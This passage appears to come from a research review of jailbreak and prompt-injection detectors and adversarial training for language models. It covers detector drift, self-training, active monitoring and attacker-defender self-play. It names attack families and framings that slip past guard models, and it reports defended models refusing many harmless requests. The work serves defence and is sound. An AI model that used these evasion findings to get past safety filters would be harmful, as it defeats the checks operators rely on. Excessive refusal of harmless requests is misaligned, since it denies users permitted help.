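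Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks like a better choice than its sibling, even though the gap between its scores on public and new prompts is almost six times as large. It scored within 3 points of its sibling on the new prompts and far higher on the public ones, and it made many fewer mistakes on harmless prompts. Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at about 8 points, so the top few guard models are hard to rank on those prompts.

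Accuracy is also hard to compare across the two sets because they contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A guard model that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points with no change in its behaviour. This difference doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result, though, because its detection rate on harmful prompts alone also fell, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

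It is much less clear that novelty caused this fall. More than half of the new prompts present the request as business or academic research, while many of the public ones ask for something openly harmful. Across all the guard models, these were the error rates:

| Prompts | Error rate |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, a public benchmark | 8.9% to 27.8%, depending on category |
| Public jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 | 56.9% |
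| New prompts with a research framing | 76.6% |
| New prompts with a business framing | 96.8% |

The two public sources differ by at least 29 points even though developers could have trained on either, so the kind of prompt evidently matters a great deal, regardless of its age. To isolate the effect of novelty, Young would also have needed new prompts of the old kinds, such as new requests in the style of JailbreakBench. He suggests that developers may have trained guard models on the public benchmarks, but acknowledges that his test can't prove it.

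Some of the "misses" may also be defensible. One of Young's example prompts from the new set asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question that might appear in a security course. His annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a company with a different policy might want its chatbot to answer.

### What a whole pipeline catches

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, which appeared at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026. They tested six filters against ten published attacks on seven language models. Five of the filters could check both the prompt and the answer. Nearly every attack was detected by at least one filter.

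That conclusion needs to be read alongside the false positives. Xin and colleagues also gave the filters 417 plain harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
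| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |

Prompt Guard flagged everything, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks doesn't show that it can tell them from harmless prompts. This may be partly because Xin and colleagues added its injection and jailbreak scores together. The injection label is mainly meant for text from outside sources, where any instruction is suspicious.

To benefit from "at least one filter", an operator has to block every request that any of the filters flags. The combined false positive rate is then at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of all the rates. With Prompt Guard included, it is 100%. On these requests, it would be between 14% and 43% with the other five filters, and between 14% and 20% with only Llama Guard and o3. The rates should be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer harmless requests about bombs or suicide.

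The optimistic conclusion doesn't depend on Prompt Guard, because o3 also did well. It usually missed both the prompt and the answer in fewer than 5% of cases, and in no more than 9% for any combination of attack and language model. But each check took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent, or nearly $10,000 a day for a service with a million daily requests.

Cheaper filters caught many more attacks when they checked answers as well as prompts. For one attack on GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers, and 13% of cases got past both checks. Using both checks would therefore cut the attack's success rate from 71% without a filter to at most 13%. The same technique was one of three in AdaptiveGuard's test, where Llama Guard read only the prompts and caught 20%. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers also check both prompts and answers.

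These results are compatible with Young's because the two studies tested different attacks against different defences. Young tested each guard model alone and only on prompts. Xin and colleagues used attacks that were already public, most of them designed to get past a chatbot's own training rather than a separate filter. Their payloads came largely from well-known benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, on which Young's guard models also did fairly well.

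The choice of test prompts can matter more than the choice of detector. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 96% of the plain harmful requests in Xin's study and 82% of those in DecipherGuard's, but only 22% of Young's harmful prompts, most of which were jailbreaks. Some of that difference may come from the instructions each team gave the model. When Young tried seven instruction templates on five guard models, one model's accuracy varied by 21 points.

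None of these studies tested newly invented attacks on a pipeline that checks the model's answers as well as the prompts. Such a pipeline might catch many of the attacks that Llama Guard missed when it read only the prompts, because a harmful answer in plain English is easier to recognise than an obfuscated request. It would probably help less with Young's business-framed prompts, where the answer may look as ordinary as the question.

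## How quickly jailbreak detectors decay

Piet and colleagues followed a detector through the months after its training, which none of the studies above did. They used about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, training the detector on the first month and testing it on the next nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The Android malware detectors decayed much faster, missing about half of all malware within three years. But even a version of the jailbreak detector that was retrained every week missed about 90% of the attacks from two families that were absent from the data.

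### Nine months without retraining

Most of the jailbreaks come from the voting website JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues reconstructed its votes from 188 archived copies and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws favoured the wrappings with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known ones. The rest favoured the wrappings that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trend. The researchers took another 900 jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites and relabelled them by hand because the original labels were unreliable. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which they found 54 hidden jailbreaks.

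The detector was a version of Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the first month's data. With false positives held at 0.1%, it performed as follows:

| Test period | Detection rate | Attacks missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the test | 99.8% | 2 |
| All nine months | 95.8% | 42 |
| Last month | 94.5% | 55 |

Much of the decline in detection seems to have come early, but the figures are too imprecise to be sure. The miss rate averaged 4.2% over the nine months, whereas a steady rise would have produced an average of about 2.9%. The 4.2% average has a margin of error of 2 points, and the last month's figure comes from a single training run. A month contains roughly 390 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 5.5% is about 21 prompts, which could all come from one or two popular wrappings.

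Tehabsim and colleagues warn that the false positive rate can change too. In a malware test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a threshold meant to allow 0.1% false positives allowed 0.62% in one later month, while the detector's AUC barely changed.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Weekly retraining on newly labelled prompts would counter the drift, but people would have to label every prompt. Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead:

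1. People label the prompts from the first month, and the developers train a detector on them.
2. The detector classifies every prompt that arrives during the next week.
3. The developers add that week's prompts to the training data, using the detector's verdicts as the labels. Nobody checks them.
4. The developers train a new detector on all the data so far, use it for the following week, and repeat the process from step 2.

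With weekly self-training, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate. It did no better when Piet and colleagues replaced its own labels with the correct label for every prompt. Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week, the current detector still caught nearly all of them, so nearly all the labels used to train the next version were right.

The method depends on a good first detector. The table gives detection rates at a 0.3% false positive rate for detectors that started with a month or a week of human labels:

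| Labels used for retraining | One month, retrained weekly | One week, retrained weekly | One week, retrained monthly | One week, retrained every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never retrained) | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The detector's own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

A self-trained detector that started with one week of labels could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. With monthly retraining, self-training gained almost nothing. At a looser 1% false positive rate, the detector that self-trained weekly caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained. Retraining less often mattered much less when the detector started with a month of human labels. In that case, a detector retrained monthly still caught 99.7% of the last month's jailbreaks.

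Self-training also worked much less well for weaker detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, the smaller model TinyLlama improved from 93.5% to 94.6% when trained on its own labels, but to 99.7% with human labels. A small classifier on top of an unmodified Llama model fell from 96.4% to 95.6% with its own labels and rose to 99.9% with human labels. The finding that human labels are unnecessary after the first month therefore comes from only one of the three detectors that Piet and colleagues tried.

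They also tried to save computation by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. Retraining on the least certain half cut the detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, and retraining on the least certain tenth cut it to 96.8%. Both rates are lower than the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. Choosing examples this way worked very well for Android malware, but there the new examples came with correct labels. In self-training, the detector has to label the examples itself, and these are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

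### When the attack family is new

Piet and colleagues then tested the self-trained detector on two families of automatically generated attacks that are not in their dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. The detector caught 9% of the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts they made and 12% of the 1,200 GCG prompts.

After nine months of drift, a detector that was never retrained would miss 55 of 1,000 familiar attacks, while the self-trained detector would miss about 3. The self-trained detector would miss about 910 of 1,000 attacks from one new family and about 880 of 1,000 from the other. Even an uncommon new family could undo the benefit of weekly retraining. If 6% of attacks came from a family that the self-trained detector misses nine times in ten, and it missed 0.3% of the rest, it would miss about 57 attacks in 1,000 overall, roughly as many as the detector that was never retrained would miss after nine months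 of drift.

Self-training is unlikely to repair this. If the detector catches one in ten of the new attacks, it labels the other nine "harmless" in its training data, and the next version learns to let them through. Detectors that adapt in other ways can recover some of the loss. The detector in *Test-Time Immunization* (2025), which keeps learning during use, raised its detection rate on one hard attack type from 18.2% to 40%.

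Some new families will be easier to detect. AutoDAN and GCG look very different from the human-written jailbreaks in the dataset, and their prompts came from only 32 and 24 wrappings, respectively, each paired with 50 payloads. Hawkins and colleagues' BERT detector caught at least 92% of each held-out type of human-written jailbreak, though most types had close relatives in its training data. Results for malware fall in between. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of monthly malware, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of them, compared with 97% to 99% of known families.

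### Active monitoring

To find new families, Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which they call active monitoring. It tests a prompt's effect on a language model and largely ignores the prompt's wording. First, a moderation service checks the model's answer for harmful content. If the answer is harmful, another language model separates the suspected jailbreak wrapping from the harmful request inside it. The system then combines the wrapping with ten other harmful requests, each involving a different kind of harm, and gives them to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

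Counting kinds of harm, not just harmful answers, helps rule out false alarms. Sometimes the small model ignores the new request and answers the original one again. All ten answers may then be harmful, but with the same kind of harm, so the count is one. If the wrapping has no effect, the model refuses and the count stays near zero. Only a wrapping that works for many different payloads gets a high count.

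| Share of jailbreak prompts caught | Self-trained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar jailbreaks, at 1% false positives | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| AutoDAN | 9% | 40% |
| GCG | 12% | 59% |

Active monitoring caught four to five times as many attacks from the new families, and Piet and colleagues found that its performance stayed constant over the ten months. The table understates its usefulness, because active monitoring does not flag jailbreaks that fail to get a harmful answer. Among jailbreaks that succeeded, it caught 95.9% of the familiar ones, 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts.

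The method takes a lot of computation, however. When Piet and colleagues used a similar check on answers to look for jailbreaks hidden in WildChat, it flagged about 1,200 of roughly 19,700 prompts. At that rate, active monitoring would have to generate ten test answers for about one request in sixteen, though it would do so less often for a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably. It also cannot start until the model has answered, so it is better suited to discovering new attacks than to blocking them.

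It also adds little as an automatic second filter. Flagging everything that either detector flags raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. In a million requests with 1,000 attacks, this would catch one more attack and raise about 1,000 more false alarms. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who could confirm a new type of jailbreak and add a few examples to the other detector's training data.

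Qian and colleagues tested two monitors designed to detect new methods in a stream of attacks. They held out one of 11 methods at a time and switched the stream to it halfway through. A monitor that used only the 12 most recent prompts detected 46% of the switches, and one that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. The new methods that most resembled a known one were the hardest to detect, as the researchers' analysis had predicted.

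Once a monitor raised an alarm, it sent every later prompt for stricter review. In a replay of recorded attacks, this increased the share of otherwise successful attacks that were blocked from 39.7% to as much as 49.7% for MTK, and from 30.4% to as much as 40.0% for Prompt Guard 2. But every prompt in these streams was an attack. In ordinary traffic, an operator would first have to pick out the attacks, which detectors fail to do when an attack family is new.

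### What the 2023 data leave out

The slow drift in Piet's data may partly result from how they built the dataset, which uses votes for 76 wrappings on one website as a proxy for use. A wrapping that has collected many votes keeps most of them, so about half of the daily draws still go to old favourites. Real attackers might abandon a wrapping as soon as it stops working, in which case attacks would change faster than the votes suggest.

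The dataset is also limited to single-message jailbreaks that people wrote to work with many different payloads. Piet and colleagues excluded attacks spread over several messages and removed more than 1,000 prompts that served only one purpose. The excluded attacks could drift at a different rate.

Their assumption that attackers don't know about the detector, or don't try to get around it, probably matters most. In February 2025, Anthropic publicly tested its Constitutional Classifiers against people who knew about the detectors and set out to beat them. The Decoder (2025) reports that someone got through all eight levels within days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. At that point nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works for many requests. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports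 that these detectors had cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and that a bug bounty programme turned up one universal jailbreak. When people are trying to beat a detector, how long it stays useful may depend more on the number of attempts than on the time that has passed.

### Attacks on a browser agent, 2025 to 2026

A more recent record covers planted instructions, or prompt injections. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, dated 30,552 distinct injections that a browser agent in commercial use had met on websites. They sorted each one by its type, its position on the page and the attacker's goal, and counted the combinations that had not appeared in any earlier quarter:

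| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | New combinations per 1,000 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 128 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 10 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 10 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that new combinations kept appearing, but these combinations also became rarer relative to the number of injections. Many may be old techniques in a new position on the page, which makes them closer to variants than to new families. The mix of known types also changed. The most common type in the last period made up 34.8% of injections, up from 21.4% in late 2025. Such a shift can change a detector's overall detection rate even if its rate for each type stays the same.

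The record can't show how often completely new families appear, because it includes only injections that triggered an existing detector or one of 25 fixed text patterns. An attack unlike any known one could have been left out.

### Fifteen updates in two months

The best evidence on how often a deployed detector needs updates comes from the security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the company's guard model since April 2026. In about two months, Sangfor identified 15 threats that the guard model handled badly, or one every four days. The system dealt with 14 of them. Sangfor's security staff took over the other, an attack in languages with little training data, after the system failed on it twice.

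For each threat, the staff spend about two hours confirming it and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 similar prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and the system keeps the 50% to 70% that should best correct the current guard model's mistakes. It trains a new guard model on these prompts and all those kept from earlier updates, so that the new version can still detect older threats. Each new version starts from the same general language model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the staff did most of the work by hand and could handle only three or four threats a month.

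Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six threats, in the order in which the system handled them. Three are new wrappings and three are new kinds of harmful content. These are the F1 scores:

| Threat | Original guard model, March 2026 | Just before its update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical-Chinese rewriting (wrapping) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
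| Territorial misinformation (content) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Physical-harm misinformation (content) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling (content) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Role-play framing (wrapping) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mathematical-symbolic obfuscation (wrapping) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Each update fixed the threat it targeted, and later updates mostly preserved earlier gains. But training on one threat helped only slightly with the next. After five updates for other threats, the guard model's score on mathematical-symbolic obfuscation had risen only from 0.58 to 0.69. The sixth update, which targeted that threat, raised the score to 0.97. Scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed about the same or rose between the first version and the last.

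The original guard model caught only 42.6% of the harmful gambling prompts, and the update for gambling raised this to 98.9%. On role-play, the original model caught 97.4% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. The update for role-play cut those false positives to 1.7% and left the detection rate almost unchanged. Counting only missed attacks would not have revealed the false positives.

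The 15 updates in two months partly reflect how quickly staff and customers found gaps that had been there from the start, so they can't be counted as 15 new attack techniques. Role-play jailbreaks, for example, were already circulating in 2023 and were new only to Sangfor's guard model. The three kinds of harmful content came in undisguised prompts, and whether a chatbot should refuse them depends partly on company policy and local law.

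Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and they chose the six threats. They drew the main test sets from the same customer traffic that had exposed each problem, which could inflate the scores. They also built three tests from published attacks that use the same wrapping techniques. On these, the final guard model scored 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.71 to 0.82 for the original. This is good evidence that an update covers variants from other sources.

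Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, which had flagged 95.5% of new jailbreaks as unfamiliar in its developers' own test. It flagged only 20% to 60% of the prompts for four of Sangfor's threats. It flagged none of the prompts for the two kinds of misinformation, because they look like ordinary questions and statements.

The 16 to 24 hours cover only the time between confirming a threat and finishing the guard model's retraining. Staff first have to notice the problem, through a customer's complaint, their own testing, published research or a cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations. Until then, the old guard model keeps screening traffic.

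## Adversarial training, from image recognition in 2014 to language models in 2026

Sangfor retrains its guard model after a new threat appears. Adversarial training is meant to find threats first, by attacking the model during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described the method in 2014 for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice.

Researchers have since used adversarial training on language models, either to train a separate detector or to make a chatbot refuse more reliably. Most of the recent work concerns refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about detectors.

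### The inner and outer steps

The inner step takes a training example and looks for the allowed change that increases the model's error the most. The outer step adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed example. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the goal as a formula, which they credit to Madry and colleagues:

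minimise over θ: the sum over i of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) over every δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its correct label, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, f_θ is the model, and L measures how wrong its output is. The change δᵢ can be no larger than ε, by one of several measures of size. For an image, L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value, L1 is the sum of all the changes, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the old and new values.

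Suppose a detector reads two numbers, a and b, and flags an input if 2a − b is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.8. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.1, the worst choice is (0.4, 0.3), which scores 0.5, so no allowed change gets this input past the detector. But swapping the two numbers gives (0.2, 0.5), which scores −0.1 and gets past. The swap changes each number by 0.3, more than the 0.1 that the inner step searches.

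The guarantee therefore covers only the training examples and the changes that the inner step can make to them. It is weaker still for a neural network, because the inner step can't check every allowed change to the input. Instead, it takes a limited number of small steps in whichever direction increases the error, and it may miss a change that would increase the error more.

For text, developers often replace this search with people or programs that write attacks. The "allowed changes" are then whatever those attackers come up with, and a new attack family may be something they never tried. (Domain-adversarial training, which tries to stop a detector from recognising where an example came from, is a different technique.)

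### Image attacks of unfamiliar types

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested whether training an image classifier on one type of change protects it from others. They used five types: L∞, L2 and L1 changes to pixels, changes to an image's JPEG encoding, and elastic deformation, which warps the picture. Each type had six or seven strengths, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained each version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a single type and tested it on all 32 attacks.

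Training on elastic deformation at the three highest strengths generally improved accuracy on strong elastic deformation but reduced it on every other type of attack. Other choices transferred better. Training on L2 changes gave slightly lower accuracy on L∞ attacks than training on L∞ changes did, but higher accuracy on all other types.

Kang and colleagues found the harm from elastic training only because they tested image changes at a range of strengths. They note that earlier comparisons used a single strength for each type of change, on lower-resolution images. One of these, Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), examines the trade-offs that arise when one model has to resist several types of change.

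Another approach is to choose a broader set of allowed changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi did this with perceptual adversarial training, which allows any type of attack that leaves the image looking much the same, however much its pixels change. This is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak doesn't have to look anything like the plain request inside it.

Kaufmann and colleagues created a benchmark of 20 image attacks to test classifiers on types of attack they had not trained on, and found that training on L∞ or similar changes could help. Casper and colleagues used 18 of these attacks, leaving out the two most like their own training attacks, to test versions of ResNet-50 saved at several points during adversarial training. Most versions were less robust to the 18 attacks than the model had been before that training. Some were more robust, which is consistent with Kaufmann and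 colleagues' finding that such training could help.

The numbers from these older experiments don't apply to language models, but the experiments do show that training on one kind of attack can give no protection against others.

### A detector for injuries in stories

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a classifier separate from the model generating the text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system in which a language model adds a sentence to a short story and a classifier blocks the sentence if it introduces an injury. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them fairly easily.

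The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Ziegler and colleagues then collected attacks on it in three rounds:

1. Paid contractors wrote 1,492 training examples meant to describe an injury that the classifier would miss. Other contractors labelled only 46% of them as injurious.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful examples, which added 12,514 more.
3. Contractors wrote another 4,904 with software that helped them find the classifier's weak points.

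After each round the researchers trained a new classifier. They removed one ordinary excerpt for every example they added, so the amount of training data stayed the same.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
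| Harmless sentences blocked in ordinary stories | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Finding a failure took about twice as long, although the 44-minute figure has a wide margin of error (31 to 67 minutes). Performance on ordinary stories hardly changed. However, 26 minutes is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only one success.

The low miss rate also depends on a very cautious threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence it thought had even a 0.2% probability of describing an injury, and as a result it blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. In the ordinary test, where 2.4% of sentences described an injury, only about 9% of the sentences the final classifier blocked did so. A story generator can replace a blocked sentence with another, but a chatbot can't do the same with a user's request.

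Training on some kinds of attack gave some protection against others. Contractors using the software needed more time against each successive classifier, including those that had not yet trained on any software-assisted examples. But the contractors, the task and the types of story were similar throughout, so these attacks were closer to variants than to new families. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the contractors' writing style, as Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech detectors seem to have done with their writers.

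Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implied. Members of the research team searched differently and found that the classifier also missed more direct injuries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they needed stronger and more varied attackers.

### Training on altered activations

Text is awkward for the inner step, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Latent adversarial training gets around this by changing the model's activations. Let f be the part of the model that turns an input into activations at some chosen layer, and g the part that turns those activations into an output. The goal becomes

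minimise over θ: the sum over i of [ the maximum of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) over every δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

This method doesn't need anyone to write an attack, and it could cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose a new jailbreak turns the request x into a very different prompt, x′. If the activations f(x′) are within ε of f(x), the inner step's search already covers them. The method therefore relies on different attack families producing similar activations when they carry the same request. A family that moves the activations further than ε is outside the guarantee, just as the swapped numbers were. Some altered activations also match no real input, so some of the training may be wasted.

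Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on Redwood's injury data, using the same kind of separate detector. They trained the detector on ordinary excerpts and tested it on the contractors' attacks. They also ran the method on ResNet-50 with the 18 image attacks. For each task, they trained many versions and plotted a curve of the best trade-offs between performance on ordinary inputs and on attacks. For images, the latent method improved the area under this curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, but for the injury detector it improved it by only 1.1% more.

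The gain on text may have been small partly because the ordinary version was already quite similar, since it altered word embeddings, the numbers with which a language model first represents each word. The image result may be somewhat optimistic, because Casper and colleagues chose which layer to alter partly by how well the model then resisted attacks. They also found the method less predictable and harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training, and did not test it on jailbreaks.

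Later studies did, but they tested a chatbot's refusals, without a separate detector. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version, in which the inner step aims at particular harmful behaviours rather than at any error. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), Yi, Li and colleagues compared several latent methods, including their own, LATPC, on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for three of their five attacks. "Adaptive Attack" is the name of a published method. The last column covers 130 harmless requests that look harmful.

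| Training | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive Attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 62.4% | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.5% | 39.0% | 85.5% | 37.2% |
| Targeted version | 0.0% | 11.3% | 12.9% | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 0.0% | 23.9% | 88.1% | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 0.6% | 17.0% | 13.8% | 26.2% |

All four methods nearly eliminated GCG, but two of them barely affected Adaptive Attack. They all made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

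LATPC's result on Adaptive Attack comes more from another component than from adversarial training. This component adjusts the activations of prompts that seem harmless but look suspicious while the model is in use. Without it, Adaptive Attack succeeded 67.9% of the time. But on another language model, Mistral 7B, the same component raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%.

The choice of harmful requests mattered just as much. The table uses requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Yi and colleagues repeated Adaptive Attack on the same models with requests from another benchmark, AdvBench. The attack succeeded 63% of the time against LATPC and 67% against the targeted version, compared with 76% against the original model. A defence that seems to stop an unfamiliar attack may therefore stop it only for certain requests.

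Refusals of harmless requests can rise far more than in this table. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the targeted method on Llama 3.1 8B. The method stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On Qwen2.5 7B, that share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

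### Training against an automated attacker

Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences in 2025 by adapting their attacks. This implies that a good score on a fixed set of attacks is at best an upper limit on how well a defence will hold up against an adaptive attacker. One response is to make the training attacks adapt too, by training one language model to attack another. The three studies below all do this to improve a chatbot's refusals, and none trains a separate detector.

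In a method first published in 2025, Liu and colleagues use one language model as both attacker and defender, an arrangement called self-play. In each round, the model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers it as the defender, and the guard model WildGuard judges the result. The attacker scores by getting either a harmful answer or a refusal of a harmless request. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, so a defender that refused everything would lose many rounds.

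They prove that a perfect version of this game would produce a safe defender. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average score must be at least zero once neither side can do better by changing its strategy. If some prompt still got a harmful answer, which scores below zero, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the game would not yet have reached that point.

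The proof has the same limit as the formula for images. It assumes the attacker can write any prompt, and it defines "safe" as whatever the judge accepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach such a point exactly.

In practice, self-play did better than training on a fixed set of attacks in most tests. These are attack success rates on Qwen2.5 14B, with ordinary conversations mixed into both kinds of training:

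| Test set | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting requests for training. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from 2023, self-play was no better than fixed attacks. It did much better there when Liu and colleagues left out the ordinary conversations, with an attack success rate of 4.0% compared with 12.2%, but the model's score on a test of general helpfulness then fell from 36.9 to 21.0.

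Self-play also reduced the success of three automated attack methods not used in training. On the same model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

Liu and colleagues think self-play works because a defender that keeps improving forces the attacker to try new tactics. When they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

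A June 2026 study from Microsoft trained the attacker and defender as two separate models. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, call their method AdvGRPO, and compare it with AdvGame, an earlier method that also uses two models but a different training algorithm. The defender is Qwen2.5 7B. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates:

| Training | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
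|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 2.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame, 7B attacker | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO cut attack success by 75% on HarmBench and 93% on WildGuardTest, but by only 39% on DAN, whose jailbreaks are older and written in a different style. Doubling the attacker's size helped a lot on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but hardly at all on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker had converged on a narrow range of attacks, so the defender was trained on few attacks like those in DAN.

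AdvGame did much better on DAN, so training an attacker and defender together doesn't always produce this weakness. But its defender also refused more often, answering only 81.2% of the harmless requests. Some of its advantage may come from refusing more requests overall rather than from better recognition of unfamiliar jailbreaks.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava measured how an attacker model's attacks become less varied. He trained Qwen2.5 14B to attack a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, and retrained the defender on the attacks that worked. He did this three times from different random starting points. At each stage he had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. He then measured the average distance between attacks for the same request, using an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar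 texts end up close together. A distance of 0 would mean that the embedding model had given the attacks identical numbers.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance before training | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.235 |
| Average distance after training | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| First attempts that succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attempts that succeeded, after training | 73% | 58% | 81% |

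The attacks became more successful against the original defender as they became more alike. The most common family, hypothetical framing, grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% near the end. In two of the runs, though, diversity rose at first, by 41% in one and 66% in the other, before it fell.

Part of the loss of diversity comes from the attacks growing longer during training, because longer attacks tend to score as more similar even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 33% instead of 36% to 40%. He also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may make the final figures look more certain than they are.

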